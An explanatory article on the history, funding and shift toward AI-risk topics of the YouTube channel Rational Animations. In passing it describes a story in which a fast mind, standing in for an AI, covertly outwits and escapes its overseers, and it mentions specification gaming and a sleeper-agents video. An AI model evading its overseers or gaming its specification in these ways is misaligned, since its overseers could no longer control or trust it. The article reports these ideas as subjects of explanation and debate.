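# Rational Animations: how the YouTube channel was founded and how it turned to AI risk

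## The launch in 2021 and the founder's stated aims

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel of animated explainers and short stories, many of them now about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Two people started it in February 2021. One of them, who goes by "Writer" on internet forums, runs the channel and writes for it. In August 2026 the channel had about 470,000 subscribers, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, which draws on public YouTube data.

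The project grew out of two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). Rationalists study how to reason and decide better, and their main forum is LessWrong, where members publish essays on topics such as probability, biases in human judgement and AI. Members of the EA movement use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, for instance by comparing how many lives different charities save per dollar. Their main forum is the EA Forum. People in both communities work on AI safety, which means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of that work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

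Writer's 2021 announcement of the channel did not mention AI. By April 2025, the channel's YouTube description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), named AI safety and alignment as its particular focus.

Writer later signed a public call for new board members as Emanuele Ascani, and in it he named Michela Biancini as the channel's co-founder.

### An older account with a new purpose

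Writer (2021) said in *Introducing Rational Animations*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum on 30 May 2021, that the channel had started in February. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that support the EA movement, gave the founders their first grant that April. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the fund's managers described the channel as "recently created by two members of the EA community". The YouTube account is older and already held videos from Writer's adolescence when he repurposed it. This is why the statistics site OutlierKit counts about 15 years on YouTube and another, vidIQ, gives 3 September 2011 as the joining date.

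Those old videos were still up in May 2021, and a forum user, michaelchen, asked about them within two hours of the announcement. They had titles like "redstone neuron in minecraft!" and "minecraft 24 hour digital clock". In Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, a material called redstone carries signals much as a wire does, so players can build working circuits with it. The neuron, which Writer built when he was 17, was a perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold.

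Another of the old videos was "epic conway's game of life". The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares, each alive or dead, which a computer updates step by step. A live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce patterns that move across the grid, collide, and build other patterns. In November 2013, users of the link-sharing site MetaFilter discussed a video of that title in a thread, *Epic Conway's Game of Life* (2013), and one of them annotated it almost shot by shot, from the small travelling patterns near the beginning to large groups of them near the end. Nobody in the thread named the uploader, but the date is consistent with Writer's statement in June 2021 that the newest of his old videos was seven years old.

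Writer gave several reasons for leaving the old material up. The most important, he said, was that most of his viewers at that point came from it. He did not say which videos had brought them, but the Conway one is the obvious candidate. It was still the channel's most-viewed video in August 2026, when OutlierKit put it at 5.5 million of the channel's 34.2 million views, or about one in six. So the first audience had probably come for cellular automata and home-made logic circuits, which would make it more receptive to a channel about reasoning than one might expect from the words "Minecraft videos".

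### What Writer announced

Writer described the mission as "producing high-quality animated videos about rationality and Effective Altruism". He wanted to spread those ideas to a broader audience and to organise fundraisers.

The animator handled animation and graphics, and Writer said he did everything else, including writing the scripts (hence his forum name), deciding the channel's direction, advertising it and talking to subscribers. He had narrated all the animated videos so far but planned to hand over the narration soon. He asked readers to treat the first three videos as trials, in which he had been "testing the waters", and said that he and the animator were still improving. The April grant was paying for the animator's equipment, six months of salary and a new narrator. Some of it might also go to paid promotion, although Writer had tried YouTube's advertisements and found the results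 disappointing. The two hoped eventually to make a career of the channel.

Writer spent much of the post asking for material. He wanted to turn LessWrong articles into videos, both old favourites and recent posts he liked, and he invited readers to suggest candidates. He also planned to post each video on the forums, with its script or an article better suited to readers there. He kept to this plan, and his later posts on LessWrong include "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an animation of an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in September 2023, and a video on ending extreme poverty, with a fundraiser attached, a month later.

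In the announcement, Writer promised never to tell viewers to join LessWrong or the EA Forum, "especially if the channel becomes big". He put this promise under the heading "Eternal Septembers", old internet slang that comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. In Usenet's early years, new students arrived every September when they got access through their universities, and they broke the local customs for a few weeks before learning them. From 1993 on, commercial internet providers let in the general public, so newcomers arrived all year and the regulars no longer had time to teach them. The regulars called this the September that never ended.

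Writer worried that a successful channel would erode the standards of forums such as LessWrong. A forum keeps its standards because most people using it already know them, and a popular video can send more newcomers in a week than the regulars can absorb. He wrote that if you tell a large audience there are plenty of cool people on LessWrong, the site "becomes Reddit pretty fast".

The rule depended on the channel's size. While the channel was small, Writer would link an adapted article in the video's description, or at least credit its author, and he would probably credit quotations on screen. If the channel grew big, he would also stop linking directly to the two forums. He asked readers to remind him if he forgot, and to tell him if the rules were "not conservative enough". No commenter on either forum asked for stricter rules.

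There is some tension in this, since a channel that exists to spread a community's ideas would be steering viewers away from the places where the community discusses them. Writer's solution was to send viewers to the texts instead of the forums. When the channel later animated "The Parable of the Dagger", another of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, an on-screen message directed viewers to a separate website that collects his essays and has no comment box. Writer explained that for the time being he would direct people there "instead of directly here".

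### The first animated videos

The three trial videos were about Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy. The Bitcoin video plainly explained how the digital currency works, and the other two each covered one error of human judgement.

The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality influence the judgement of all the others, so that people think someone good-looking is cleverer or more honest than the evidence supports. Writer's video on it focused on the people it disadvantages, and its title began "Why Your Life Is Harder When You Are Ugly". Another video, whose title began "Why You STRUGGLE to Finish on Time", covered the planning fallacy. Clearer Thinking (2016), an organisation that offers free courses on reasoning, defines this as the tendency to underestimate the time and resources that a project will take. For example, a student might allow three days for an essay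 when the last three each took a week. The usual remedy is to ignore the plan for a moment and ask how long similar tasks took before.

Both titles open with a complaint that a new viewer scrolling through YouTube might recognise as their own. The technical term comes later, in the second half of the title or in the thumbnail. Someone who has never heard of cognitive biases can click because they are always late, and then learn the name of the bias behind it.

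The argument of a fourth video, "If You Want to Find Truth You Need to Step Into Cringe", is the best documented, because michaelchen criticised it in detail in a comment on 6 June. It was probably the video on "a rationality topic" that Writer had announced for 1 June. "Cringe" is internet slang for behaviour that is painfully embarrassing to watch. The video opened with the thesis that anyone who honestly seeks the truth and decides to tell it will at some point have to accept looking cringe to most people. It supported this with an example from internet culture, in which a person who admits to being a "weeaboo", a Westerner with an outsized enthusiasm for Japanese pop culture, is telling the truth and other people find it cringe.

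Writer's critic liked the other three videos but did not think this one made a solid argument, and the objection is a good one. If you are a weeaboo, you already know it, and the only downside is the embarrassment of saying it aloud. The title is about *finding* truth, which mostly means truth about the outside world, and one embarrassing confession doesn't show whether fear of embarrassment stops people from finding it. To show that, the video needed a different sort of example, such as a person who looked into an unfashionable idea, lost face over it, and turned out to be right. A similar claim, that people avoid questions whose answers might make them look foolish, is reasonable, but the example doesn't support it. Because the channel has "rational" in its name and effective altruism in its description, michaelchen thought every video ought to have a rigorous argument.

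A later viewer, electroswing, complained in *electroswing's shortform* of a bad microphone in some of the old videos and a "generic overly cheery" American voice in others, and found the cartoon dogs and cats in one of them off-putting. By then the channel had a bigger budget and a different narrator, the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles, and electroswing advised hiding the old videos or recording them again. In 2021, however, michaelchen had called the animation "really awesome", praising the quality of the art and how clearly it conveyed the subject.

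### Objections from the forums

On 31 May, the announcement's first day, Writer asked why people were voting it down "so much" when the comments were neutral to positive, and wondered whether he should have waited until he had better videos to show. One reader of the LessWrong copy of Writer's *Introducing Rational Animations* neither liked nor disliked the videos, and so had left a friendly comment but no vote. The reader suggested that if many people did the same while a few who disliked the project voted against it, the total would be negative even though hardly anyone was opposed. A second reader suspected that the forum was used to seeing finished or already successful projects, and argued that people doing creative work need encouragement and criticism well before that stage. The score on the EA Forum recovered to 43.

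The written objections were more specific. Nathan_Barnard did not want effective altruism (EA) and rationality so closely tied together in public, because rationality seemed likely to attract hostility that would spread to EA. As evidence, Nathan_Barnard cited a Reddit group that exists to mock rationalists, the widespread dislike of anything that feels like Silicon Valley, and the recent quarrel between the *New York Times* and the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander. With less confidence, Nathan_Barnard also cited the hostility towards Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister with an interest in rationalist ideas. Another user, Linch, found the worry reasonable but "something of a lost cause".

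Writer answered that the most unreasonable haters should not get to decide what the channel said. He added that the channel would stand on its own and that its link to EA and LessWrong would not be a core part of the brand, but he partly retracted this in a footnote, saying it was too early to tell and "not true right now". He did say that the channel would probably not link to the forums. He had made the rule against advertising them to protect the forums from the channel's audience, but it also gave EA a little protection from the channel. He defended the connection itself too, arguing that EA is more or less rationality applied to altruism. Neel Nanda agreed, saying that he had come to EA through the rationalist community and might not have done so otherwise. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. Barnard's examples show that rationalists had critics, which nobody doubted, but they leave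 open whether a cartoon about the planning fallacy would lead those critics to target EA as well.

The longest exchange was about the Minecraft videos. MichaelA (a different user from michaelchen) thought they made the channel look confusing or unprofessional to a newcomer. Writer admitted that the animator had said the same, then asked to vent. He said the redstone neuron was one of the coolest things he had ever made, possibly the first of its kind, and that people would dismiss it as cringe because it was in a game for children. He thought a new channel needed to be good but didn't need to look professional, and that making everything as boring as possible would be "YT suicide".

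MichaelA replied that the problem was less Minecraft than inconsistency. People who know Apple would forgive it for selling snack bars next to its phones, but a customer who saw the same mixture at an unknown company would reasonably leave, because there are hundreds of other suppliers and even fifteen seconds of investigation may not be worthwhile. MichaelA was also willing to bet, without having gathered any data, that educational channels with a clear focus tend to be better than those with an unrelated set of gaming videos, which would make the viewer's snap judgement sensible. MichaelA thought an animated series that used Minecraft to explain rationality would be fine if the titles made this clear.

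Writer called this "all correct" but disagreed about how much it mattered. He expected new videos to push the old ones to the bottom of the page, where they would have almost no effect on how people saw the channel. He pointed to Vsauce, a very large science channel with many off-topic early videos. He would consider hiding the Minecraft videos for a while, but he disliked the idea, partly because viewers from the old days were writing in to welcome him back. His forecast about newcomers' impressions was plausible, and the channel did grow, but the old material stayed prominent, as the Conway video is still the channel's most viewed. Writer said the exchange was moving him towards a less quirky look, or towards dropping the rationality and EA label while keeping the topics. The second option would have gone a long way towards meeting Barnard's objection, but the channel kept its name.

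michaelchen said the titles of the first three videos didn't make clear what they had to do with rationality, and that the words "Halo Effect" in one thumbnail were easy to miss. He suggested that people had perhaps downvoted the post because of that first impression. A title about an everyday complaint gets strangers to click, but it also makes LessWrong readers think they have landed on a self-help channel. Writer accepted the criticism without arguing and changed the titles of the first two animated videos, which he reported on 18 June as "the actionable thing I could do". That month he also added links between the two forum copies of his post, as MichaelA had suggested.

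Writer did not directly answer michaelchen's most serious point. In a YouTube comment, Writer had said that he would rather defy social rules than accept them, since this sometimes backfires but usually brings a very large benefit when it works. That policy is sensible for someone who bears the losses himself, but michaelchen warned that some of the losses here would fall on the reputation of rationality and effective altruism (EA). The warning drew on an essay by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about why EA should not rush into translations. Todd argued that broad outreach is hard to reverse because a message stays around for years once it is out, so a bad first version also harms later efforts. He called this the risk of "lock in".

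How far that applies to a small YouTube channel is debatable. Even michaelchen disagreed with much of Todd's essay and did not think any of the videos so far had been risky. Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, wrote in EA Funds' report that spring that Todd's arguments applied much more to Chinese than to many other languages, and he approved money for a Czech translation. The first translation of a movement's vocabulary sets the words that everyone afterward has to use, while one weak video among many has little lasting effect unless a great many people see it.

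The warning raised the question of whether anyone read Writer's scripts before they became videos. michaelchen wrote that Writer would ideally get honest comments from rationalists, effective altruists and people who were neither, since the videos were for the general public. Writer's reply about the titles did not say whether he had such readers. Two days later MichaelA, who shared some of the concern about accidental harm, invited him to a new chat group where people in EA who made films, stories and journalism could ask each other for feedback. Writer accepted within 15 minutes.

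## Grants, from a $30,000 trial to a nonprofit studio

In April 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund granted Rational Animations $30,000, which paid for the animator's equipment and salary and a new narrator. Buck Shlegeris explained the decision in a report that EA Funds published that May, and said he did not expect the channel to produce much good work. His argument for funding it anyway is the fullest explanation any funder has given for backing the channel.

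### Shlegeris's case for the first grant

Shlegeris started his reasoning with Robert Miles's channel, which explains AI safety. He thought Miles's videos did a lot of good, partly by introducing people to the subject. He also suspected that someone who had already taken in five hours of material on AI safety would get more involved after a sixth. The videos also helped people who were already engaged to understand recent progress, and one of his main reasons for liking the 80,000 Hours podcast was that it did the same.

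This fits a channel about AI safety better than the one Shlegeris was funding, whose trial videos were on other subjects. He imagined the founders growing into people who could offer original perspectives on "EA-related topics", and did not say that he expected them to turn to AI. But he hoped they might repeat the success of an AI safety channel, which he used as his model before Writer had mentioned AI in any announcement.

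Shlegeris thought the new videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as Miles's, but he was persuaded by the chance that they would improve, which he considered high enough to justify the founders spending some time on more videos. They seemed dedicated, and they understood EA ideas clearly. They also wanted feedback, so he worried less that they would put out something poor or harmful. Writer's replies on the forums that spring mostly support this. The founders also knew someone, whom Shlegeris did not name, who could "maybe" give them useful advice about succeeding on YouTube.

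He also considered what the money would achieve if the channel never made much strong content, "which seems like the most likely outcome". The founders would still have learned to produce videos, a skill other EA projects could use. That reason is weak on its own, because it would justify a small grant to almost any willing beginner, so the case for Rational Animations also depended on the small chance of another Robert Miles. Shlegeris made much the same argument elsewhere in the round for a programme of workshops for teenagers, which he thought would probably be worth the money even if it largely failed.

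If the founders applied for a renewal, Shlegeris planned to judge them mostly on whether their work seemed high-quality, and not on views or subscribers. He gave no reason, but a sensible one would be that people who need a large audience within six months will make whatever attracts one. The titles of the early videos suggest Writer already felt that pressure. The drawback of this standard is that a good video with few viewers introduces few people to its subject.

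The fund was fairly generous that spring, making 26 grants from the 58 applications it didn't reject at a glance. The grants totaled $1.22 million, of which Rational Animations received about 2.5%. Max Daniel, another of the managers, wrote that he was most uncertain about how good a project had to be to deserve any money. He could imagine a reasonable strategy under which the committee made fewer than five grants. Rational Animations probably wouldn't have received one of them, since its own backer expected it to disappoint.

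In the same round, Shlegeris approved $24,000 for A Happier World, a YouTube channel run by Jeroen Willems, who had just finished a master's degree in television directing. He called the argument for this grant similar, but he also cited a finished video about pandemics that had impressed him very much. For Rational Animations, he praised the people and didn't single out any video.

Shlegeris gave no probability, so the channel's later success does not show that he was wrong to call failure the most likely outcome. A fund that makes many small grants can expect most of them to achieve little. Rational Animations did well enough that Miles himself later became its narrator.

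### The larger grants that followed

The next funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021, seven months after the first $30,000. It had invited applications from outreach projects that could get more people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that could kill a large share of humanity. It gave another $1,000,000 in May 2023.

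Open Philanthropy's largest award came in February 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), the grant record of the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away part of the fortune made at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also made a grant between the awards of 2021 and 2023. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, put it at $400,000. The grant's date and purpose in the table come from an entry for the same sum in Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)*, part of a site that collects data on grants.

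| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $30,000 | Funding a YouTube channel recently created by two people in the EA community |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000, in two grants | Animation costs for videos about AI and AI risk, and about rationality, EA and transformative technology |
| May 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 | Animated videos explaining rationality and EA to a broader audience |
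| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Same as November 2021 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | €2,740,000 over two years (about $2.98 million), later roughly halved | Same as November 2021 |

Open Philanthropy described all three awards in the same words, putting AI and AI risk first. The FTX entry, from six months after the first award, does not mention AI and reads much like Writer's announcement of May 2021. This difference makes it hard to argue from the descriptions alone that funders pushed the channel towards AI. The funders may have repeated different parts of what Writer told them, and Open Philanthropy may have written up its 2021 grants some time after making them. Still, by the end of 2021 the channel probably had a large funder whose main interest was AI risk.

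Writer and Open Philanthropy also had different aims for the videos. Writer wanted to spread ideas to a broad audience without sending it to the forums, while Open Philanthropy funded the videos to get more people working on catastrophic risks. The aims are compatible, since a viewer can take up a career in AI safety without ever posting on a forum, but a video that a million people enjoy and then forget would serve Writer's aim far better than Open Philanthropy's.

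### The halved grant and the FTX money

The table lists grants as awarded, and at least one was later reduced. Open Philanthropy first announced the 2024 grant as €2,740,000. Good Ventures recorded that it was halved to €1,370,000 in January 2025. A later version of the funder's text, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, gives €1,379,162 (about $1.51 million) and dates the latest change to October 2025.

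The reason for the halving does not appear in these records. It came three months after the US tax authority recognised Rational Animations as a charity, so one guess is that Open Philanthropy ended the old arrangement midway and paid the rest to the new American organisation under a separate grant. The channel may also have needed less money than planned, or the funder may have lost some enthusiasm.

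Abramovitch and Austin first estimated the channel's funding at roughly $3.5 million by totaling the grants they could find and adding about 10% for donors they had missed. Rational Animations then told them that its grants came to $4,395,132. If the last award in the table is halved, the awards add up to only about $3.2 million, which means nearly $1.2 million came from somewhere else. If it is counted at its original size, they add up to about $4.7 million, or $300,000 more than the channel reported. A partly paid FTX grant, instalments still to come or changes in the exchange rate could explain the excess.

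It is unclear whether the FTX money arrived in full. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, six months after the award, and the Future Fund's staff resigned, saying they could no longer process grants. Abramovitch and Austin counted the whole $400,000 but gave no payment dates.

Grants that FTX had already paid were also at some risk, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can sometimes sue to recover money it gave away and use it to repay creditors. The deadline for such claims over FTX's grants was November 2024, according to an EA Forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. After that, a recipient was probably safe unless the estate had already sued it or signed an agreement with it to pause the time limit. The risk applied to everyone the Future Fund had supported, and there is no sign that the estate pursued Rational Animations.

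Any gap the bankruptcy left in the budget was brief. Open Philanthropy's $1,000,000 arrived six months later, and by June 2023 Writer was hiring. But the channel became more dependent on one funder, since every grant in the table after the bankruptcy is from Open Philanthropy.

The 2024 award was for two years, which would have ended around February 2026. It is unclear whether the channel has received any grants since that award. Longterm Wiki lists none from 2025 or 2026, but it also leaves out the 2021 and 2023 grants, so its list is weak evidence that there were none.

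### From two people to a studio

The larger grants let Writer pay other people for much of the work he had been doing himself. He ran a script contest with a prize of $5,000 and the possibility of a job, and offered $500 for suggesting existing work that the channel could use unchanged. He promised that either a team of nine animators or an animation studio would turn the winning script into a video much better than anything the channel had made. He also said he might hire contractors, including an illustrator and a fact-checker.

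According to Writer's *Rational Animations is looking for an AI Safety scriptwriter* (2023), the channel had two writers working on it consistently by June 2023, and he was looking for another, as well as a lead community manager. Recruits would start with a trial period at full salary.

Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost also wrote for the channel, working on a science-fiction comedy whose episodes each showed a different way for AI to go wrong. In *RA bounty looking for feedback on screenplay about AI risk*, the project published the draft and offered $500 for criticism that led to a major rework, such as rewriting at least two episodes from scratch, and $100 for smaller improvements to the story's credibility or entertainment value. The channel was now paying strangers for the kind of criticism that michaelchen had recommended, but anyone who answered was probably a forum reader, so the bounty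 would have revealed less about how people outside those communities saw the story.

In March 2024, a month after its largest award, Rational Animations began offering its services to outside clients. It would take on a whole animation or any stage of one, from visual development to editing. It also offered production management and writing, including turning research into explainers or screenplays. When asked whether it would specialise, perhaps in work for other studios or for charitable causes, it said it was not committing to any niche for now.

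The announcement gave no reason for taking on paid work. Such work could have reduced the channel's dependence on grants or kept animators busy between its own videos, but it could also have taken their time away from the videos that funders were paying for. The project had started with one animator and now had enough staff to sell production services.

### Charitable status and the board

The organisation behind the channel became a recognised US charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code in October 2024. Such a charity generally pays no federal income tax on its donations, and American donors can deduct what they give. In return, it may not pass its profits to the people who control it, though it can pay them a reasonable salary.

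PlainCharity's *Rational Animations Inc*, which draws on US tax records, gives an address in Dover, Delaware, and classifies the organisation under arts, culture and humanities. It lists revenue of $128,000 and assets of $101,000 for an unspecified year. These figures are much smaller than the grants, which may be because the filing covers only the new charity's first months. The earlier money must have gone to the founders directly or through another body, since the charity did not yet have its tax status.

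At first, everyone on the board worked for Rational Animations. In his call for new directors, Ascani (Writer) listed himself as president and treasurer, his co-founder Michela Biancini as a member and Kristy Steffens as secretary. The two founders were also partners. Ascani called the board's makeup "not ideal" and said it needed directors without a conflict of interest, especially to set staff pay.

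If both founders stood aside from a vote on a founder's salary, only Steffens would be left, and she would be voting on the pay of the organisation's president while working for it herself. This conflict of interest is also a practical problem, because US tax rules penalise insiders who take excessive pay from a charity. A salary is easier to defend if directors with no stake in it approved it after checking what similar jobs pay.

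Ascani wanted at least two directors who did not work for Rational Animations and did not expect to. They would meet online every quarter, approve the strategy and main policies, review the organisation's performance, and handle decisions where staff had a conflict of interest. The role was unpaid, with a renewable one-year term, and he estimated it would take 10 to 30 hours in a typical year. Two new directors would be outnumbered if all three staff directors stayed, but they would outvote Steffens when the founders stood aside. Ascani looked for people involved in AI safety, effective altruism or media production, or with experience of running nonprofits. Someone from AI safety or effective altruism could be independent of the payroll and still share the founders' view of the channel's purpose.

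The call probably dates from late 2025 or the first half of 2026. Ascani said the channel had 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views, slightly fewer than in August 2026. It is unclear whether any independent directors have joined since.

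## How the videos moved from rationality to AI risk

After the trial videos on Bitcoin and human error, Rational Animations turned to space, and only later to AI. Later in 2021, Writer scripted an explanation of the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared implausibly early. Many stars will burn for far longer than the universe has existed, so if life can arise on their planets, most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson proposes that some civilisations, the "grabby" ones, expand quickly and take over the space around them. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisations can appear, so any young civilisation has to be an early one.

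Robin Hanson's grabby aliens model is a very different subject from the planning fallacy. In *Robin Hanson's Grabby Aliens model explained*, Writer told forum readers that the topic might matter to them because the model was a plausible account of how part of the far future will unfold. The channel also came to AI through its interest in the far future.

### The first video about AI

The earliest known video with AI at its centre, *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)*, came out on 24 July 2022. It adapted Holden Karnofsky's essay series "The Most Important Century", which argues that economic growth has been speeding up over the long run of history and could soon speed up enormously. The video's description named AI as the technology most likely to cause this and as the source of most of the danger. The video also described one possible route to artificial general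 intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, and discussed when AGI might arrive.

Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script for the channel's first AI video, according to the credits in *The most important century* (Barnett, 2022). Ajeya Cotra wrote several paragraphs while giving feedback, Karnofsky reviewed the text and suggested changes, and Writer made light edits. Karnofsky, whose views the video presented, was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the channel's largest funder, and Cotra worked there. Open Philanthropy had been paying for the channel's animation since November 2021, under a grant whose stated purpose already put AI first.

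Writer credited all of them openly, and there is no sign that the funder asked for the video. Writer had been inviting suggestions from forum readers since 2021, and Karnofsky's essays were popular with them, so Writer might well have chosen the essays anyway. But viewers who saw only the cartoon would have had no reason to suspect the connection.

The channel still covered topics other than AI at this point. Its next video was about making the future go better a million years from now. In October 2022, it released *How to take over the universe (in three easy steps)*, a mock tutorial based on a paper by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. According to the video, a civilisation could reach as many as four billion galaxies with six hours of the Sun's energy. The paper's plan is to dismantle the planet Mercury to build solar collectors, then use their power to launch probes that copy themselves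 on arrival. In the forum post, the channel called the video "our highest-quality video so far".

A month later, on 26 November, Writer (2022) asked the EA Forum for video ideas in *What videos should Rational Animations make*. He particularly wanted to know which videos would best serve a goal of the respondent's choosing. This open-ended request suggests that the channel had not yet settled on AI safety.

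### The hiring post of June 2023

On 16 June 2023, Writer wrote in a post advertising several jobs, "Our highest-priority topic is becoming AI Safety." He gave no reason for the change, but he mentioned how much had been happening lately in AI alignment and governance. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four days after his question to the forum.

The move to AI safety was still under way. Of the two consistently active writers, only Writer wrote scripts about AI safety, and he wanted to publish many more of them in the coming months and years. He offered $50 to $150 an hour for a second AI safety scriptwriter. At the top rate, he would cap the work at ten hours a week, at least for the first few months. He said that good previous writing about AI safety would help an applicant enormously, and that an education in mathematics or AI would also help. He also wanted someone to write shorts, YouTube's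 very brief videos, about news that the long animations were too slow to cover.

The most revealing job was that of lead community manager. Writer described a path, which he called a funnel, from watching a video to studying the subject:

1. The channel makes videos about AI safety.
2. Viewers arrive on its Discord server, a group chat that the channel runs.
3. The manager talks to the most interested people and sends them things to read.
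4. Those who decide to study get book clubs or weekly meetings, modelled on AGISF, a well-known introductory course in AI safety.

Two artists and a moderator would help the manager. Writer also announced that the videos would soon contain "many more calls to action".

In 2021, Writer had promised never to tell viewers to join LessWrong or the EA Forum. The funnel kept to the wording of that promise because it sent viewers to a place the channel owned. It also addressed the worry behind the promise, since Writer planned to pay someone to teach newcomers away from the forums.

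Writer's purpose had changed since 2021, when he wanted to spread ideas to a broad audience. Now he also wanted to pick out "the most hardcore followers" and help them gain skills in one field. That brought his aims much closer to the stated goal of Open Philanthropy's funding, which was to get more people working on catastrophic risks.

Geoffrey Miller, who assigned the channel's videos in a class he taught on the psychology of effective altruism, replied that writing for Rational Animations probably did more good than many research jobs at EA think tanks. He gave no argument for the comparison.

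### The videos by subject

The table counts the known full-length videos, drawn mainly from announcement posts by Writer and his colleagues on the EA Forum and by Writer on LessWrong. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are minimums. The table excludes Shorts, which the channel began making in late 2023.

| Period | Videos | Directly about AI | Stories with a lesson about AI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
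| 2021 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| July to December 2023 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Undated, by August 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three stories count as lessons about AI: "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", "That Alien Message" and "The King and the Golem", a fable about whether a king can trust an artificial servant. "The Goddess of Everything Else", a myth about evolution and cooperation, and "The Parable of the Dagger", a story built around a logic puzzle, are counted under other subjects. A video about uploading a human mind to a computer and one about s-risks, possible futures containing suffering on an enormous scale, are also counted elsewhere, though both touch on AI and could reasonably be counted as lessons about AI instead. Two more adaptations of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, "Sorting Pebbles" and "The Power of Intelligence",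 were out by autumn 2023 and probably belong to the months before the 2023 row begins.

On a strict count, AI was the subject of a quarter of the videos in both late 2023 and 2024, and six out of seven in 2025. Including the three stories raises the share to three eighths for late 2023 and half for 2024. Including the videos on mind uploading and s-risks as well raises it to half for late 2023 and five eighths for 2024. On any of these counts, the big change came in 2025, about a year and a half after the hiring post. In the meantime, the channel covered extreme poverty, forecasting, deaths from diarrhoea, and charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. One of the AI videos from that time, "The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd", was about a coding mistake at OpenAI that trained a language model to produce the most obscene text it could.

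The delay probably had a lot to do with who could write about AI safety. Allen Liu, who posted the videos on poverty, mind uploading and s-risks, was the main scriptwriter of a May 2025 video about when AI will automate all mental work. The video explained a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that uses formulas from economics. John Burden was the main author of another AI script later that year. By then the channel no longer depended on Writer alone for AI safety scripts.

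Writer also changed how he chose topics. In *All of Writer's Comments + Replies*, he explained that he had been using a big spreadsheet with guesses about each idea's impact, its popularity and how easy it would be to adapt. He was now drafting a list of AI safety topics to prioritise, partly because some of them build on others. Scoring each idea separately tends to produce a more varied channel than following a list in which one topic prepares viewers for the next.

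Little is documented about the channel after the summer of 2025. The most recent video that Rational Animations posted on LessWrong is the one on "sleeper agents", discussed below. The channel stayed active, and according to OutlierKit, its latest upload as of August 2026 was from about mid-July. OutlierKit named two recent successes. "What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI" is about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from the people around it. "Do they know that we know that they know?" is about common knowledge, in which everyone knows something and also knows that everyone else knows it. The second topic would have suited the channel in 2021, but two titles are too few to tell whether the near-total concentration on AI lasted.

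OutlierKit also automatically sorted 48 videos by topic, putting 16 under AI safety, 12 under effective altruism and global progress, and 7 under parables. The sample includes videos on mathematical simulations like the Game of Life, so it seems to include the channel's early years, which would explain why only a third of it is about AI.

### Adapting a story

Many of the AI videos came from one of two methods, adapting an existing story or explaining a piece of research.

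At first the adaptations barely changed the text. "Sorting Pebbles" and "The Power of Intelligence" followed Yudkowsky's originals exactly. For "The Parable of the Dagger", Writer added a short scene at the end and cut words such as "replied" and "said", which viewers don't need when they can see the characters. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" needed more changes, which Yudkowsky approved, because the original referred to other articles. Yudkowsky also became a more direct source after he and Writer met at a conference in 2023. Writer invited him to the channel's private Discord server, where he could write down his thoughts for the writers to condense.

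By September 2024 the channel was rewriting its source material. Writer (2024), in *That Alien Message*, credits Arthur Frost with heavily adapting the script, which Yudkowsky reviewed. The story begins in a world like ours whose people are somewhat cleverer, so that one in a thousand is an Einstein instead of one in a million. One night the stars start to brighten and dim, one per second.

In Yudkowsky's essay, people work out that the flickering is a message from outside their universe. They have a great deal of time to think between signals, and they infer how the senders' world works from very little data. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans eventually outwit them without being noticed. The reader sides with the humans throughout the story, but they are in the position of an advanced AI running on somebody's computer, and the slow aliens represent us.

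This is clever because people can quite easily imagine how they would get out of a box, even though they struggle to see how a program shut in one could be dangerous.

An EA Forum user, titotal, called it "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". The people in the story have a whole universe to compute with and can run real physical experiments, while an AI has only the little computing power we give it. Titotal argued that humanity as a whole will tend to have more computing resources than an AI until the AI has taken over part of the world, and that getting that far is much of the difficulty.

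The story makes it plausible that a fast, clever mind could learn a lot from little evidence, and I think the objection fails against that claim because the size of the mind's computer matters less there. The story is much weaker evidence that such a mind would win, because the author gave one side the better resources, so I think the objection succeeds on that point. A viewer caught up in the plot could easily miss the difference between the two claims.

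### Explaining research

The explainers build up to a published result. An early one covered specification gaming, in which an AI does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. Another covered scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI work that is too long or difficult for people to judge.

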